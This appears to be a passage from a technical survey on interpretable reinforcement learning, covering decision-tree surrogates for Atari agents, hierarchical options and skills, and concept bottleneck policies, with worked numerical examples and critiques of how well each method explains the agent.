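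Surrogates for one agent can also differ greatly in form. *MoËT* (2019) divides the states between several small trees instead of fitting one large tree. In one task, its best surrogate combined two trees that had no tests and each gave a fixed output, so most of the explanation was in the rule that combined them. The best VIPER tree for the same agent was six tests deep.

### Trees for Atari agents

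Agents that play Atari games receive images. To avoid tests on single pixels, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) uses a network to compress the recent screens into 16 numbers and fits its surrogates to those. The paper studies agents trained with the algorithms DQN, PPO and A2C on MsPacman, a maze game with 9 actions, and RoadRunner, a chase game with 18.

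Qian and Zhao's method extends SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025 for simple tasks with two actions. SILVER searches for states on the boundary between two actions. Qian and Zhao collected states from 1,000 episodes for each agent, calculated SHAP scores for the 16 features in each state, and grouped the states by their scores into as many clusters as there were actions. For each pair of clusters, they selected the state whose scores came closest to being the same distance from both centres.

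The original method infers the action at a boundary from the clusters, which is ambiguous when a state lies near several clusters. Qian and Zhao therefore label each boundary state with the action the trained policy takes there. Each pair of actions contributes one example, so each surrogate is fitted to only 36 examples for nine actions or 153 for eighteen.

The surrogates' fidelity was a poor predictor of how well they played. In MsPacman, a surrogate for the PPO agent had a fidelity of 82.9% but performed noticeably worse than the agent. In RoadRunner, a tree matched the DQN agent in only 54.7% of states but earned slightly more reward than the agent.

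In *ReShap*, a later version of the method, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) drop the search for boundaries and fit the surrogate to every state the agent visited. They still calculate SHAP scores, but only as a separate description of which features matter. They also add LunarLander, a task where the agent lands a spacecraft and the features are physical quantities such as speed and angle.

They compared trees with two other surrogates. Logistic regression calculates a weighted sum of the features for every action and picks the highest. Linear regression calculates a single number and rounds it to the number of an action. The table shows the reward each surrogate earned as a percentage of the original agent's:

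| Task and agent | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

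Linear regression does badly because action numbers are only labels. If actions 2 and 8 are about equally likely, the regression may output 5, which could be an unrelated move.

For the DQN agent in LunarLander, the tree had higher fidelity than logistic regression (78.0% against 73.0%) but earned less than a quarter as much reward. The logistic surrogate earned almost twice as much as the agent it was imitating, so it must have avoided some of the agent's serious mistakes. It could therefore mislead someone who wanted to understand why the agent lands badly.

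Qian and colleagues also cut the trees they print to three levels so that people can read them, but they measured reward and fidelity with the full trees. A good score for the full tree therefore does not guarantee that the printed one is accurate.

### When the tree has only one leaf

The A2C agents in MsPacman and RoadRunner are missing from the table because each took the same action in every recorded state, so its tree was a single leaf with no tests. The MsPacman agent took action 8 in all 173,506 states, and the RoadRunner agent took action 4 in all 278,159.

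The surrogate matched the agent perfectly in both cases, so comparing types of surrogate was pointless. But the trees also showed that when these agents played without randomness, nothing on the screen changed what they did. A person who saw only their scores might have assumed that they were responding to the game. Counting the agents' actions would also have revealed the problem, but the trees made it obvious.

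Qian and Zhao's earlier tree, fitted for an A2C agent in RoadRunner, had several tests. The two agents may have been different, so the trees do not necessarily contradict each other.

### Following a tree by hand

Both papers include a study of whether people can use a MsPacman tree. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and Qian and colleagues recruited 50 people. In each of four questions, participants received the tree and the feature values for a game state, and had to work out which action the tree would output. The researchers recorded answers and response times, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

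One question in the later study gave feature 12 as about 6,893, feature 4 as 765 and feature 2 as 6,188. Qian and Zhao's tree first tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,305, and finally whether feature 2 is at most 6,695. All three conditions are true, so the tree outputs action 7.

Qian and colleagues say their questions are for the new tree, but that tree tests feature 13 first, and the questions don't include a value for it. The questions fit the earlier tree, so participants probably used that one.

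A person can answer correctly by comparing numbers, without knowing what any feature represents or what is happening in the game. Answers were also scored against the tree's action, which may differ from the network's. The study therefore tests whether people can follow the tree, and a high score would not show that they understood the agent. Because every participant had a tree, the study can't establish how much the tree helped.

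The unnamed features also make automated explanations less informative. Qian and colleagues used a language model to turn paths through the tree into text. For one MsPacman state, the explanation was that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and two other features were below theirs. The text also described the agent as treating this as a situation of high certainty, because it had taken action 7 in 99.7% of the recorded states that reached the same leaf. That percentage measures how well the leaf separates the agent's actions, but the agent could still have been close to choosing another action in every one of those states.

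A path is much easier to understand when it uses physical features. In LunarLander, one path in the tree for the PPO agent applies when the craft is descending and is not turning quickly in one direction, and it ends with firing the main engine. A reader can judge whether that makes sense, although the path may not reflect how the network chose the action.

### Interpretable by design or explained afterwards

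Cynthia Rudin and colleagues argue that high-stakes decisions should come from models that are interpretable by design. A surrogate with a fidelity of 0.9 gives a different action from the network in one state out of ten, and the reader doesn't know which states. If the surrogate matched the network perfectly, people could use it and discard the network. Rudin also disputes that good performance requires an opaque model. The maze theorem by Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin supports her view for one kind of task, although the trees it guarantees can be too large to read as a whole.

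Exact conversion answers the first objection because the tree always gives the same output as the network. But the tree is usually no easier to understand than the network, so converting it does little to answer Rudin's case for simpler models.

A common reply is that surrogates are useful for verification and debugging. Bastani and colleagues demonstrate this with a simplified version of Pong, in which the player has to keep a ball from passing a paddle. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that matched the network's perfect score. An automated solver then searched all permitted starting states and found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in this situation. The solver then proved, in under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses.

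The original network did not have this fault, so someone who used the tree to debug the network would have found a problem that wasn't there. The proof for the repaired tree also does not apply to the network, and Bastani and colleagues say they cannot know whether the network fails in other states. To benefit from the proof, an engineer has to let the tree play in place of the network.

Used in this way, VIPER is compatible with Rudin's position, because the network is only a teacher and the policy that finally acts is a tree. Bastani and colleagues justify training a network first on the grounds that networks may perform better mainly because they are easier to train, even when a tree could represent an equally good policy. The difficulties that Kohler and colleagues had in training trees directly are consistent with this explanation. However, Topin and colleagues warn that imitation produces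 a poor policy when a tree cannot approximate the expert well.

The disagreement is sharper when the network stays in control and people read the surrogate to understand it. They can then use the surrogate to form hypotheses, but they need to check each one against the network. This was easy for the one-leaf trees because the agents' recorded actions confirmed the finding. To test a claim such as "the agent attacked because A was weak", an experimenter would have to change A's health and observe how the network responds.

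A decision tree with hundreds of nodes is far too large for a person to take in, but its simple structure makes it much easier for a computer to verify than a neural network. Bastani and colleagues calculated how much a Pong state could change before their 769-node tree would choose a different action, and the calculation took less than three seconds per state. For a separate network trained on the same game, a verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

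## Choosing a subgoal or skill first

VIPER's very large tree for a running robot had to pick a new movement at every step. A tree that chooses only what to do next in broad terms can be far smaller. In a two-level policy, the higher level makes this broad choice by picking a subgoal, such as fetching the coffee, or a skill, such as a practised movement of a robot's arm. The lower level then chooses the actions until a stopping condition holds.

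The higher level's choices are the sub-decisions a person reads. Each one covers several actions, so the record of them is short. But the lower level also receives the observation, and it may do a great deal that the record leaves out.

### The parts of an option

The usual formal description of a skill is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, define an option $\omega$ by three parts:

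- the initiation set $I_\omega$, which contains the states where the option may start;
- the option's own policy $\pi_\omega(a \mid s)$, which chooses actions while the option runs;
- the termination function $\beta_\omega(s)$, which gives the probability that the option stops on reaching state $s$.

A separate policy $\pi_\Omega(\omega \mid s)$ chooses among the options. It picks one, waits until that option stops, and then picks again.

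Suppose the agent in the two-enemy game has two options, "hunt A" and "hunt B". Each may start whenever its enemy is alive. Its policy moves towards the enemy until it is in range, then attacks. It always stops when the enemy falls, and stops with probability 0.5 on any other turn that leaves the agent's own health below 0.3. One episode might begin like this:

| Turn | Option | Action and result | Chance of stopping | Outcome |
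|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hunt B (new choice) | moves towards B | 0 | continues |
| 2 | hunt B | attacks B, and own health drops to 0.25 | 0.5 | continues |
| 3 | hunt B | attacks B, and B falls | 1 | stops |
| 4 | hunt A (new choice) | moves towards A | 0.5 | continues |

On turn 3, the agent is still following the choice it made on turn 1, when it was healthy. The higher level made no new choice on turn 3, so a person who wants to know why the agent is still fighting with so little health has to look at the termination function.

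The probability that option $\omega'$ is active next, after option $\omega$ has led to state $s'$, is

$$P(\omega' \mid \omega, s') = (1-\beta_\omega(s'))\,\mathbf{1}[\omega'=\omega] + \beta_\omega(s')\,\pi_\Omega(\omega' \mid s')$$

If the higher level would choose "hunt B" again with probability 0.6 when the option ends after turn 2, then "hunt B" is active on turn 3 with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$. The first 0.5 is the probability that the option continues, and the other 0.3 is the probability that it ends and the higher level chooses it again. A useful record therefore has to include when the agent chose each option as well as which was active.

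### Coffee first or mail first

In some systems, the designer names the subgoals and the agent learns only how to order them. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks* calls its agent ALCS and tests it in a small office grid. In the Coffee and Mail task, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the office with both a coffee and the mail. The designer supplies three subtasks (coffee, mail, office) and a function that detects when the agent has completed one. The agent must learn that it needs all three and that the office comes last.

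The higher level receives the state and the ordered list of subtasks completed so far, and picks a subtask. The lower level receives the state and that subtask, and picks a move. ALCS makes both choices at every step, so its subtasks have no stopping condition, and the higher level can switch subtasks at any step.

The lower level learns from a reward of 1 for completing the chosen subtask, while the higher level learns from the reward for the overall task. Each move also updates the lower level's estimates for the other subtasks, so an agent that happens to pass the mail during another subtask learns something about fetching mail.

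The agent earns the reward if it gets the coffee and the mail, in either order, and then goes to the office. Which route is shorter depends on where the agent starts, and discounting makes the shorter route worth more. After training, the higher level picks coffee first from one marked starting position and mail first from another. Earlier methods described the task with an automaton, a diagram of the permitted orders, which includes both orders but doesn't show which one the agent will follow from a given position.

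To report the agent's future plan, ALCS searches for the shortest continuation that earned a reward in training. This makes the reported plan a weaker part of the explanation. In Coffee and Mail, only one sensible continuation is left once the agent has chosen coffee. In another task, the agent collects four packages in any order. After the first package, there are six equally long ways to order the other three, so if training has recorded them all, the search returns whichever it reaches first. The higher level does not use this search to make its next choice, so the agent may well depart from the reported plan.

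### Subgoals with exact definitions

An agent can also discover its own subgoals and still describe them precisely. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery* (Demin and Ponomaryov, 2022) studies an agent that collects items on a 25 by 25 grid. It can pick up a type 2 item only after a type 1 item, and a type 3 item only after a type 2 item, but it isn't told this order. It has sensors for the nine cells around it and another that registers whether it has just picked something up.

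The agent first learns rules about its actions, such as "if a type-3 item is on the right and I turn right, the item will be in front". It then joins these rules into short plans. One plan for collecting a type-3 item is to turn right and then move forward, but this often fails because the agent has not yet collected a type-2 item.

To find out what is missing, the agent tries adding to its plans the condition that it has previously been in a particular state. Suppose it has stepped onto a type-3 item 20 times and picked it up only the 5 times it had already collected a type-2 item. Adding that condition raises the plan's success rate from 0.25 to 1. In the experiments, the agent adopted a state as a subgoal if the condition raised the success rate by at least 0.2. The agent then adds a new term, which Demin and Ponomaryov call HasType2, to its vocabulary and can use it in all its rules.

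Applying the same procedure to HasType2 can produce another subgoal below it, and this can repeat to any depth. When the agent acts, it works on the lowest subgoal it hasn't yet achieved. With three item types, an agent that could discover only one subgoal struggled, while an agent with no limit on subgoals performed well after its first round of learning.

The agent defined HasType2 to mean that it has stood on a type-2 item and picked it up, and the lower level also consists of readable rules. This precision depends on having a few sensors with meaningful values. The results, which Demin and Ponomaryov call preliminary, come only from grids of this kind.

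### A tree that chooses among sixteen skills

In one simulated kitchen, a robot arm receives 60 numbers at every step and must output 9. *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this manageable for a decision tree by first reducing the arm's movements to a short list of skills.

They start with recordings of the arm doing various things and cut them into segments of 10 steps. A network called the encoder turns the states and actions of each segment into a vector $z_e$. The system then replaces this vector with the nearest one in a fixed list, the codebook:

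$$k=\arg\min_j \lVert z_e-e_j\rVert_2$$

With a codebook of two vectors, $e_1=(1,0)$ and $e_2=(0,1)$, an encoder output of $(0.9, 0.2)$ is about 0.22 from $e_1$ and 1.20 from $e_2$, so the segment is assigned to skill 1. A second network, the decoder, receives the current state and the codebook vector and learns to reproduce the recorded action. Training adjusts both networks and the codebook together so that a few vectors (16 in the kitchen codebook) capture as much of the recorded movement as possible.

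The decoder then becomes the lower level. Every 10 steps, the higher level picks one of 16 skills by number. The decoder looks up that skill's vector and, at each of the next 10 steps, combines it with the current state to compute the 9 continuous numbers that move the arm. As an option, each skill can start in any state, and its stopping condition is that 10 steps have passed.

The higher level is a soft decision tree with six layers of tests and 64 leaves, and each leaf gives a probability for every skill. Wen and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the tree to earn reward, with a penalty if its choices differ too much from the skills expected from the recordings in that state. They then run the agent for 1,000 episodes and fit an ordinary tree to the soft tree's choices.

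They tested the method on four tasks in which a simulated arm has to complete several subtasks in order, such as opening a microwave and then moving a kettle. The table gives the average number of subtasks completed. SPiRL is a neural network that chooses from a continuous range of skills, and VQ-SPiRL is one that chooses from a codebook.

| Method | Kitchen 1 | Kitchen 2 | CALVIN | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
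| SPiRL | 3.08 | 2.82 | 2.80 | 1.48 |
| VQ-SPiRL | 2.97 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 1.69 |
| Tree copying SPiRL's actions | 2.11 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| SkillTree, soft | 2.90 | 2.58 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| SkillTree, ordinary | 3.06 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.00 |
| SkillTree, ordinary, selected data | 3.25 | 2.62 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

The tree that copied SPiRL directly had to choose the arm's movements at every step. It did badly even with almost 1,000 leaves, while SkillTree needed only 64. This is good evidence that choosing skills instead of movements makes trees workable for such tasks.

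The comparison with neural networks is less clear. The version in the last row scores higher than SPiRL on three of the four tasks, but Wen and colleagues discarded the agent's less successful episodes before fitting that tree. They did not do the same for SPiRL's network. Without this filtering, both versions of SkillTree score lower than SPiRL on three tasks. Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation in the results, which was often between 0.4 and 1.4 subtasks.

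In the VQ-SPiRL results, the loss in score from making the agent readable seems to come mainly from reducing its movements to a short list, and much less from using a tree to choose among them. Replacing continuous skills with a codebook lowered a neural network's score on three tasks. Replacing that network with a soft tree lowered the score slightly on two tasks and raised it on the other two.

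An even smaller tree, with three layers and so at most seven tests, completed an average of 3.03 subtasks in the first kitchen task. Each test compares one position of the arm or of an object with a threshold. However, a path through the tree ends in a number such as "skill 5", which readers can't interpret until someone finds out what that skill does.

### Skills cut from a trained network

SkillTree learns its skills from recordings. In *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition*, Alikhasi and Lelis (2024) look for skills inside networks already trained for other tasks. As the previous section explained, a ReLU network is equivalent to a tree that tests whether each unit is on or off. Alikhasi and Lelis treat each branch of this tree as a separate small policy.

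The example network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden units, and it outputs the probability of one of two actions. If both units are off, the output is $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$ whatever the inputs, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If only the first unit is on, the output is $\sigma(-2x_1-x_2)$. Each formula can serve as a separate policy.

A hidden unit can be forced on, forced off or left to work normally, so a network with $d$ hidden units in one layer contains $3^d$ policies. Ten units give 59,049. Alikhasi and Lelis turn each policy into an option by running it for a fixed number of steps, and they consider every number up to the length of the longest recorded episode. They kept their networks small so that they could examine every possibility.

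These options do not explain the original network. The state determines which of the network's units are on, so each of its formulas applies only in some states. An option takes one of these formulas and keeps using it as the state changes, even where the network would have switched to another.

### Why fewer decisions speed up learning

Alikhasi and Lelis cut up the network to help agents learn new tasks, and the way they select options shows how this can help. Early in training, an agent chooses almost at random. If it has $n$ equally likely choices and a successful episode needs $M$ decisions, it must try about $n^M$ sequences to find that episode. Adding an option increases $n$, but it can reduce $M$ by much more.

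In one navigation task with three actions (turn left, turn right, move forward), options reduced an episode from 39 decisions to 10. Choosing all 39 actions correctly at random would take about $3^{39}\approx 4\times10^{18}$ attempts. If the agent had two options as well as the three actions, choosing all 10 correctly would take about $5^{10}$, or 10 million. Alikhasi and Lelis add options one at a time until this kind of estimate stops falling, and they calculate it on tasks other than the ones the options came from.

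Their options sped up learning. In the hardest of three navigation tasks, with the goal in a distant room, only the agent with these options learned the best policy. Agents whose options came from whole networks did worse, which suggests that cutting the networks helped.

Options can also help an agent adapt when its task changes. Bacon and colleagues trained agents to reach a doorway in a building with four rooms, then moved the goal after 1,000 episodes. Averaged over 350 runs, the agent with options recovered faster than two agents that used only single actions.

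All of this concerns how quickly an agent finds reward. The estimate that Alikhasi and Lelis minimise depends on the number of choices and decisions, so an option lowers it by the same amount whether or not anyone can say what the option is for.

### Options that shrink to one step

Bacon and colleagues wanted an agent to learn its options from reward alone, with the designer specifying only how many there should be. Their method, option-critic, adjusts the options' policies and termination functions at the same time. To decide whether an option should stop in state $s$, it uses the advantage

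$$A_\Omega(s,\omega)=Q_\Omega(s,\omega)-V_\Omega(s)$$

Here $Q_\Omega(s,\omega)$ is the expected return if the agent stays with option $\omega$, and $V_\Omega(s)$ is the expected return if it chooses again. Training makes stopping less likely where the advantage is positive and more likely where it is negative. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies the same rule to networks that pass each input to a few specialised parts.

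In the four-rooms environment, options tended to stop near doorways, which are natural subgoals, although the agent was given no information about doorways.

But the rule is biased toward stopping. If the higher level always picks the best option, $V_\Omega(s)$ is the highest value of any option, so the advantage is never positive. Training can then make stopping more likely but never less. Bacon and colleagues observed that options shrank over time, which they expected because an agent can solve any such task with single actions. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) also warns that options trained for return tend to disappear in the long run.

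When every option lasts one step, the record has one option per action and is no easier to read than the actions themselves. The agent can still score as high as before, so its score does not reveal this problem.

Option-critic's remedy is to add a small margin $\xi$ to the advantage. Suppose the current option is worth 0.805 and the best alternative is worth 0.81. The advantage is −0.005, so the agent learns to stop the current option. With $\xi=0.01$, it becomes +0.005, and the agent learns to continue the option. Harb and colleagues later interpreted such a margin as a deliberation cost, meaning that a new option has to be better than the current one by at least that much to justify switching.

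A long option may also continue after it stops being useful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, describes work by Harutyunyan and colleagues on the conflict between the efficiency of long options and the flexibility of short ones. They let the agent act with one stopping rule while it learns another, so that it can learn short options from experience with longer ones. SkillTree's timer prevents options from shrinking at all, but only the lower level, not the tree, can then respond to what happens within the 10 steps.

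### One option that does everything

A margin that is too large causes the opposite problem. If the best option is worth 0.81 and the worst 0.60, a margin of 0.3 makes the adjusted advantage positive for every option, so they all learn to continue. Whichever option the agent picks first then runs until the end of the game, and the record contains only "option 1", which is accurate but useless as an explanation.

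The agent need not lose any reward here either. An option's policy can be a neural network that receives the whole state, so one option can contain a complete strategy for the task. Training for reward does nothing to make the agent divide its behaviour among several options in a way a person would find natural.

Alikhasi and Lelis select options using different tasks from the ones the options came from. An option that runs an entire trained policy for a full episode would be ideal by their measure, because it reduces that episode to one decision. But it would be of little use in any other task.

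Option-critic produced a readable division of behaviour in Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine. When the agent had only two options, one specialised in moving up and the other in moving down. This agent was simpler than those in Bacon and colleagues' main Atari experiments, which had eight options and, they report, scored better than an earlier agent without options in three of four games.

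### Labels that misdescribe the behaviour

Saulières identifies four hierarchical systems, including one that Shu, Xiong and Socher published in 2018, whose higher- or lower-level policies have symbolic labels or plain-language descriptions. A label such as "fetch the mail" is more informative than "option 1", but it describes the behavior that the designer intended or the higher level selected, and the lower level may do something else.

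ALCS shows that a selected subgoal can leave out something the agent needed to earn its reward. In the paper's simplest task, the agent has to bring coffee to the office, and it often picks up the coffee by chance on the way there. The higher level can therefore select "office" from the beginning and still succeed. The record would show the agent heading for the office, but not that it needed the coffee to earn the reward.

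This also interferes with learning, because the higher level never learns that coffee matters. ALCS therefore rewrites its training data. For example, if the agent completes coffee at step 9, mail at step 15 and the office at step 27, ALCS records the higher level as choosing coffee up to step 9, mail up to step 15 and the office after that, regardless of what it actually chose. When the researchers removed this correction, the agent learned poorly even in the coffee task.

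The correction encourages the higher level to choose subtasks that match what the lower level will achieve, so it should make the labels more accurate, though any given label may still be wrong. An experimenter could check the labels by holding the subtask at "mail" from many starting positions and counting how often the agent collects the mail before anything else.

Researchers can also mislabel a skill when they name it by watching the agent use it. In one of Alikhasi and Lelis's tasks, the agent needs a particular sequence of four actions to move one square. One of its options produces whole moves, such as down or right, and is easy to describe. Another is shorter, and its effect depends on when the agent uses it. Using it twice in a row can move the agent up, or can complete a move to the left and begin a move up. An observer who had seen only the first case might label the option "half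 of an upward move" and misread the second.

To find out what SkillTree's skills do, Wen and colleagues overrode the tree and forced the agent to use a single skill throughout. They did this for each of the 16 skills and measured how often the agent completed each of seven kitchen subtasks. The skills differed in which subtasks they completed and how reliably, so the tree's choice affects what the arm does. A success rate for each subtask also describes a skill more accurately than a single name, because a skill may contribute to several subtasks.

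The timing of such a test matters. Wen and colleagues freeze the decoder after the first stage but keep adjusting the codebook while they train the tree. The vector for skill 5 can therefore change, and a description based on the original recordings may no longer fit the skill.

### How much the lower level decides

In a successful kitchen episode shown by Wen and colleagues, the tree made 25 choices, often picking the same skill several times in a row. Each choice was one of 16 possibilities, so the record of choices contains at most 100 bits of information. Over the episode's 250 steps, the decoder computed 2,250 numbers to control the arm. A reader can follow how the tree picked each skill, but the decoder, a neural network, determined the arm's path, grip and speed.

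This is a bypass in the sense used earlier, because the decoder receives the state directly. Here it is not necessarily a fault, since the arm has to adjust to where the kettle is, and a skill that ignored the state would miss it. It is therefore reasonable to require that the skill determine which object the arm ends up moving, but not that it alone determine every action, as the strict chain requires. The test with a single skill held throughout gives some evidence that the skill does determine the object. A more direct test would be to switch skills in the middle of an ordinary episode and see whether the arm turns to a different object.

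The hidden part matters most when something goes wrong. If the arm knocks over the kettle, the tree can show that the agent had selected a skill that usually moves the kettle, but this doesn't help find the cause, which could be in the decoder or in the recordings the decoder learned to imitate.

Demin and Ponomaryov avoid the problem by making both levels readable, but they still can't give a reason for every move. Their agent's plans are at most four actions long and start from something it can sense nearby. When no plan applies, the agent moves at random until one does, so there is no reason to report for those moves. It spends more of its time moving randomly as it clears the items around it.

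## Recognising named concepts before acting

Demin and Ponomaryov's agent could define its subgoals exactly because its sensors already had clear meanings. An agent that plays from images starts with thousands of pixels instead. A concept bottleneck policy first turns the image into a short list of named facts, or concepts, such as "the ball is left of the paddle", and then chooses an action from that list alone:

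$$\pi(s)=f(g(s))$$

The concept predictor $g$ maps the state to the list, and the action stage $f$ maps the list to an action. In the two-enemy game, $g$ might predict from a picture of the board that A is near and that A is weak, and $f$ might output "attack A" when both are true.

The image can affect the action only through the list of named concepts, but each concept may also contain information that its name does not suggest.

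### Two losses and millions of labels

Reward alone does not teach a network what "near" means. Training therefore reduces the sum of two losses, which are numbers that measure how badly the network is doing:

$$L=L^{RL}+\lambda_C L^{C}$$

The first is the usual reinforcement learning loss. The second, the concept loss, compares the predicted concepts with the correct labels, and $\lambda_C$ sets its weight. For a yes-or-no concept, the concept loss is usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that $g$ gives to the correct label. If A is near and $g$ gives "A is near" a probability of 0.68, the loss is about 0.39. If the probability is 0.95, the loss is about 0.05.

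This approach needs a label for every state the agent meets in training. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, report that an earlier method used between 1 and 15 million labels on each of their five tasks. Their own method repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays, and the method keeps a random selection of the states, because consecutive states are almost identical.
2. Several concept predictors judge the selected states. An annotator labels the states on which they disagree most.
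3. The main predictor $g$ learns from the new labels.
4. With $g$ frozen, $f$ learns to earn reward. The better policy then reaches new states, and the cycle starts again.

For concepts with a few possible values, disagreement is 1 minus the share of predictors that output the most common value. If three of five predictors classify a door as open and two classify it as closed, the disagreement is 0.4.

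LICORICE earned nearly as much reward as an agent given the true concepts, using 300 labels in each of two grid games, 500 in an image-based version of CartPole, 3,000 in Boxing and 5,000 in Pong. In CartPole, the best alternative way of using 500 labels earned only 36% as much. However, each label covers every concept in a state, so 300 labels in a game with 12 concepts amount to 3,600 separate judgements. The labels came from the games' code and memory, and human annotators would make more mistakes.

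When GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that accepts images, supplied the labels instead, the agent earned 83% and 88% of the maximum in the grid games but less than 25% in the other three. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer model only for the easier task of answering yes-or-no questions about photographs of a robot arm's surroundings, such as whether a door is open. A concept predictor learns from these answers, and a decision tree uses the predicted concepts to pick the arm's next skill. On four real tasks, including making coffee, ConceptTree had higher completion rates overall than the other methods tested.

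### The opponent's paddle in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents called SCoBots, which use two lists in sequence. The first contains the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size. Fixed formulas then compute the second, which contains relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to act on these relations, and the VIPER algorithm converts the network into a decision tree that plays the game.

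The SCoBots outscored agents with ordinary image networks in seven of nine Atari games. The comparison favours them, because they read the objects from the game's memory and received extra rewards in some games. The tree for Pong showed that the agent based its moves on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball. In 100,000 frames of random play, their vertical positions had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be a more reliable sign of where the ball is.

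To check this explanation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of both the SCoBots and the ordinary agents fell to the level of random play. Feature attribution had not revealed the problem in the ordinary agents, because its maps highlighted both paddles and the ball. The agents had never met an invisible opponent in training, which could account for part of the fall. A second test, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, is less open to this objection.

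Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training a new agent, which could play with or without a visible opponent. It scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the agent that had the full list, so the score alone would not have revealed the problem.

The distance between the paddles was accurate and meant exactly what its name suggests, but it helped the agent track the ball only because of how the opponent plays. When a neural network estimates the concepts, their values can also contain information that their names do not cover.

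### How a score carries an extra fact

Suppose the agent in the two-enemy game has only one concept, "A is near". The best action is to attack if A is both near and weak, and to move otherwise. After training, the concept predictor gives these scores:

| Situation | Score for "A is near" | Rounded | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is far | 0.10 | no | move |
| A is near and healthy | 0.62 | yes | move |
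| A is near and weak | 0.68 | yes | attack |

Every rounded answer is correct, but the action stage attacks only when the score is above 0.65. This is leakage, because the stage uses the difference between 0.62 and 0.68 as a signal of whether A is weak, which is not on the list.

Training can favour using the score for one concept to carry another fact. Suppose A is weak in half of the states where it is near, and the right action, which depends on whether A is weak, earns 1 while the wrong one earns 0. If the score for "near" were 0.68 in all of these states, the agent could not tell them apart and would earn 0.5 on average. Lowering the score to 0.62 when A is healthy raises the average reward to 1 and adds only 0.046 to the average concept loss. A larger $\lambda_C$ would push both scores towards 1, but scores of 0.98 and 0.99 could carry the same fact while adding about 0.005 to the average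 concept loss.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage using mutual information:

$$I(\hat C;Y)>I(C;Y)$$

Here $\hat C$ is the score, $C$ is the true answer and $Y$ is the best action. If A is near half the time and weak half the time regardless of distance, the true answer provides 0.31 bits of information about the best action. The score provides 0.81 bits, so 0.5 bits have leaked.

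Ordinary checks miss leakage because the concepts remain accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of an image classifier that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". In a policy, an experimenter could look for leakage by changing a concept's score from 0.62 to 0.68 while keeping the image the same. Both scores mean "near", so if the action changes, the action stage is using more than the concept's name.

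The risk depends on how the two stages are trained. If they train together, reward can lead the predictor to encode extra useful information in its scores. LICORICE prevents this by freezing the predictor while the action stage learns, though the scores may still contain extra information by accident. The risk is greater in ConceptTree because its concept predictor is also trained to make its scores useful for predicting the right skill, and its tree can place a threshold anywhere between 0 and 1, including between 0.62 and 0.68.

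A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of image classifier and found an average leakage of 0.0523 for the standard concept bottleneck and 0.0017 for an energy-based model. The energy-based model's score was so low because it bypassed its concepts completely and predicted the label from the image.

### What yes-or-no concepts cost

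The direct fix is to round each score before passing it to the action stage. Both 0.62 and 0.68 become 1, and the agent again earns 0.5 on average when A is near. Adding "A is weak" to the list of concepts would recover the lost reward while keeping the information visible. The predictor could still encode A's health by labelling a near but healthy enemy as far away, but that label would be a detectable error.

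Evidence from image classification suggests that rounding concept scores to yes or no often makes classifiers perform worse or need more concepts. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), classifiers with yes-or-no concepts initially performed far worse than the paper's own models, which keep graded scores but penalise extra information. They caught up only after a person had corrected a large share of their concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026) found that classifiers with graded concepts needed fewer concepts on every dataset and matched or improved accuracy on most.

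Games add a further difficulty because many useful concepts are quantities. In Skiing, one SCoBot turns right when a flag is more than 15 pixels away. To write this as a yes-or-no concept, a designer would have to guess the 15-pixel limit in advance. Ye and colleagues count seven concepts in Pong, but making each possible value a separate yes-or-no question would turn them into a list of 1,848, which is far too long to read.

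### Correcting a concept by hand

A person who sees a wrong concept can overwrite it. To simulate this, Ye and colleagues first corrupted the concepts of trained agents. In three of the four games, they changed each concept at random with probability 0.2, and reward fell considerably. They then restored the true values one concept at a time, starting with the most helpful, and reward rose again. In one grid game, correcting a single concept, whether a door was open, changed the agent's action. The errors were artificial and independent, whereas a real predictor that mistakes one object for another may get several concepts wrong at once.

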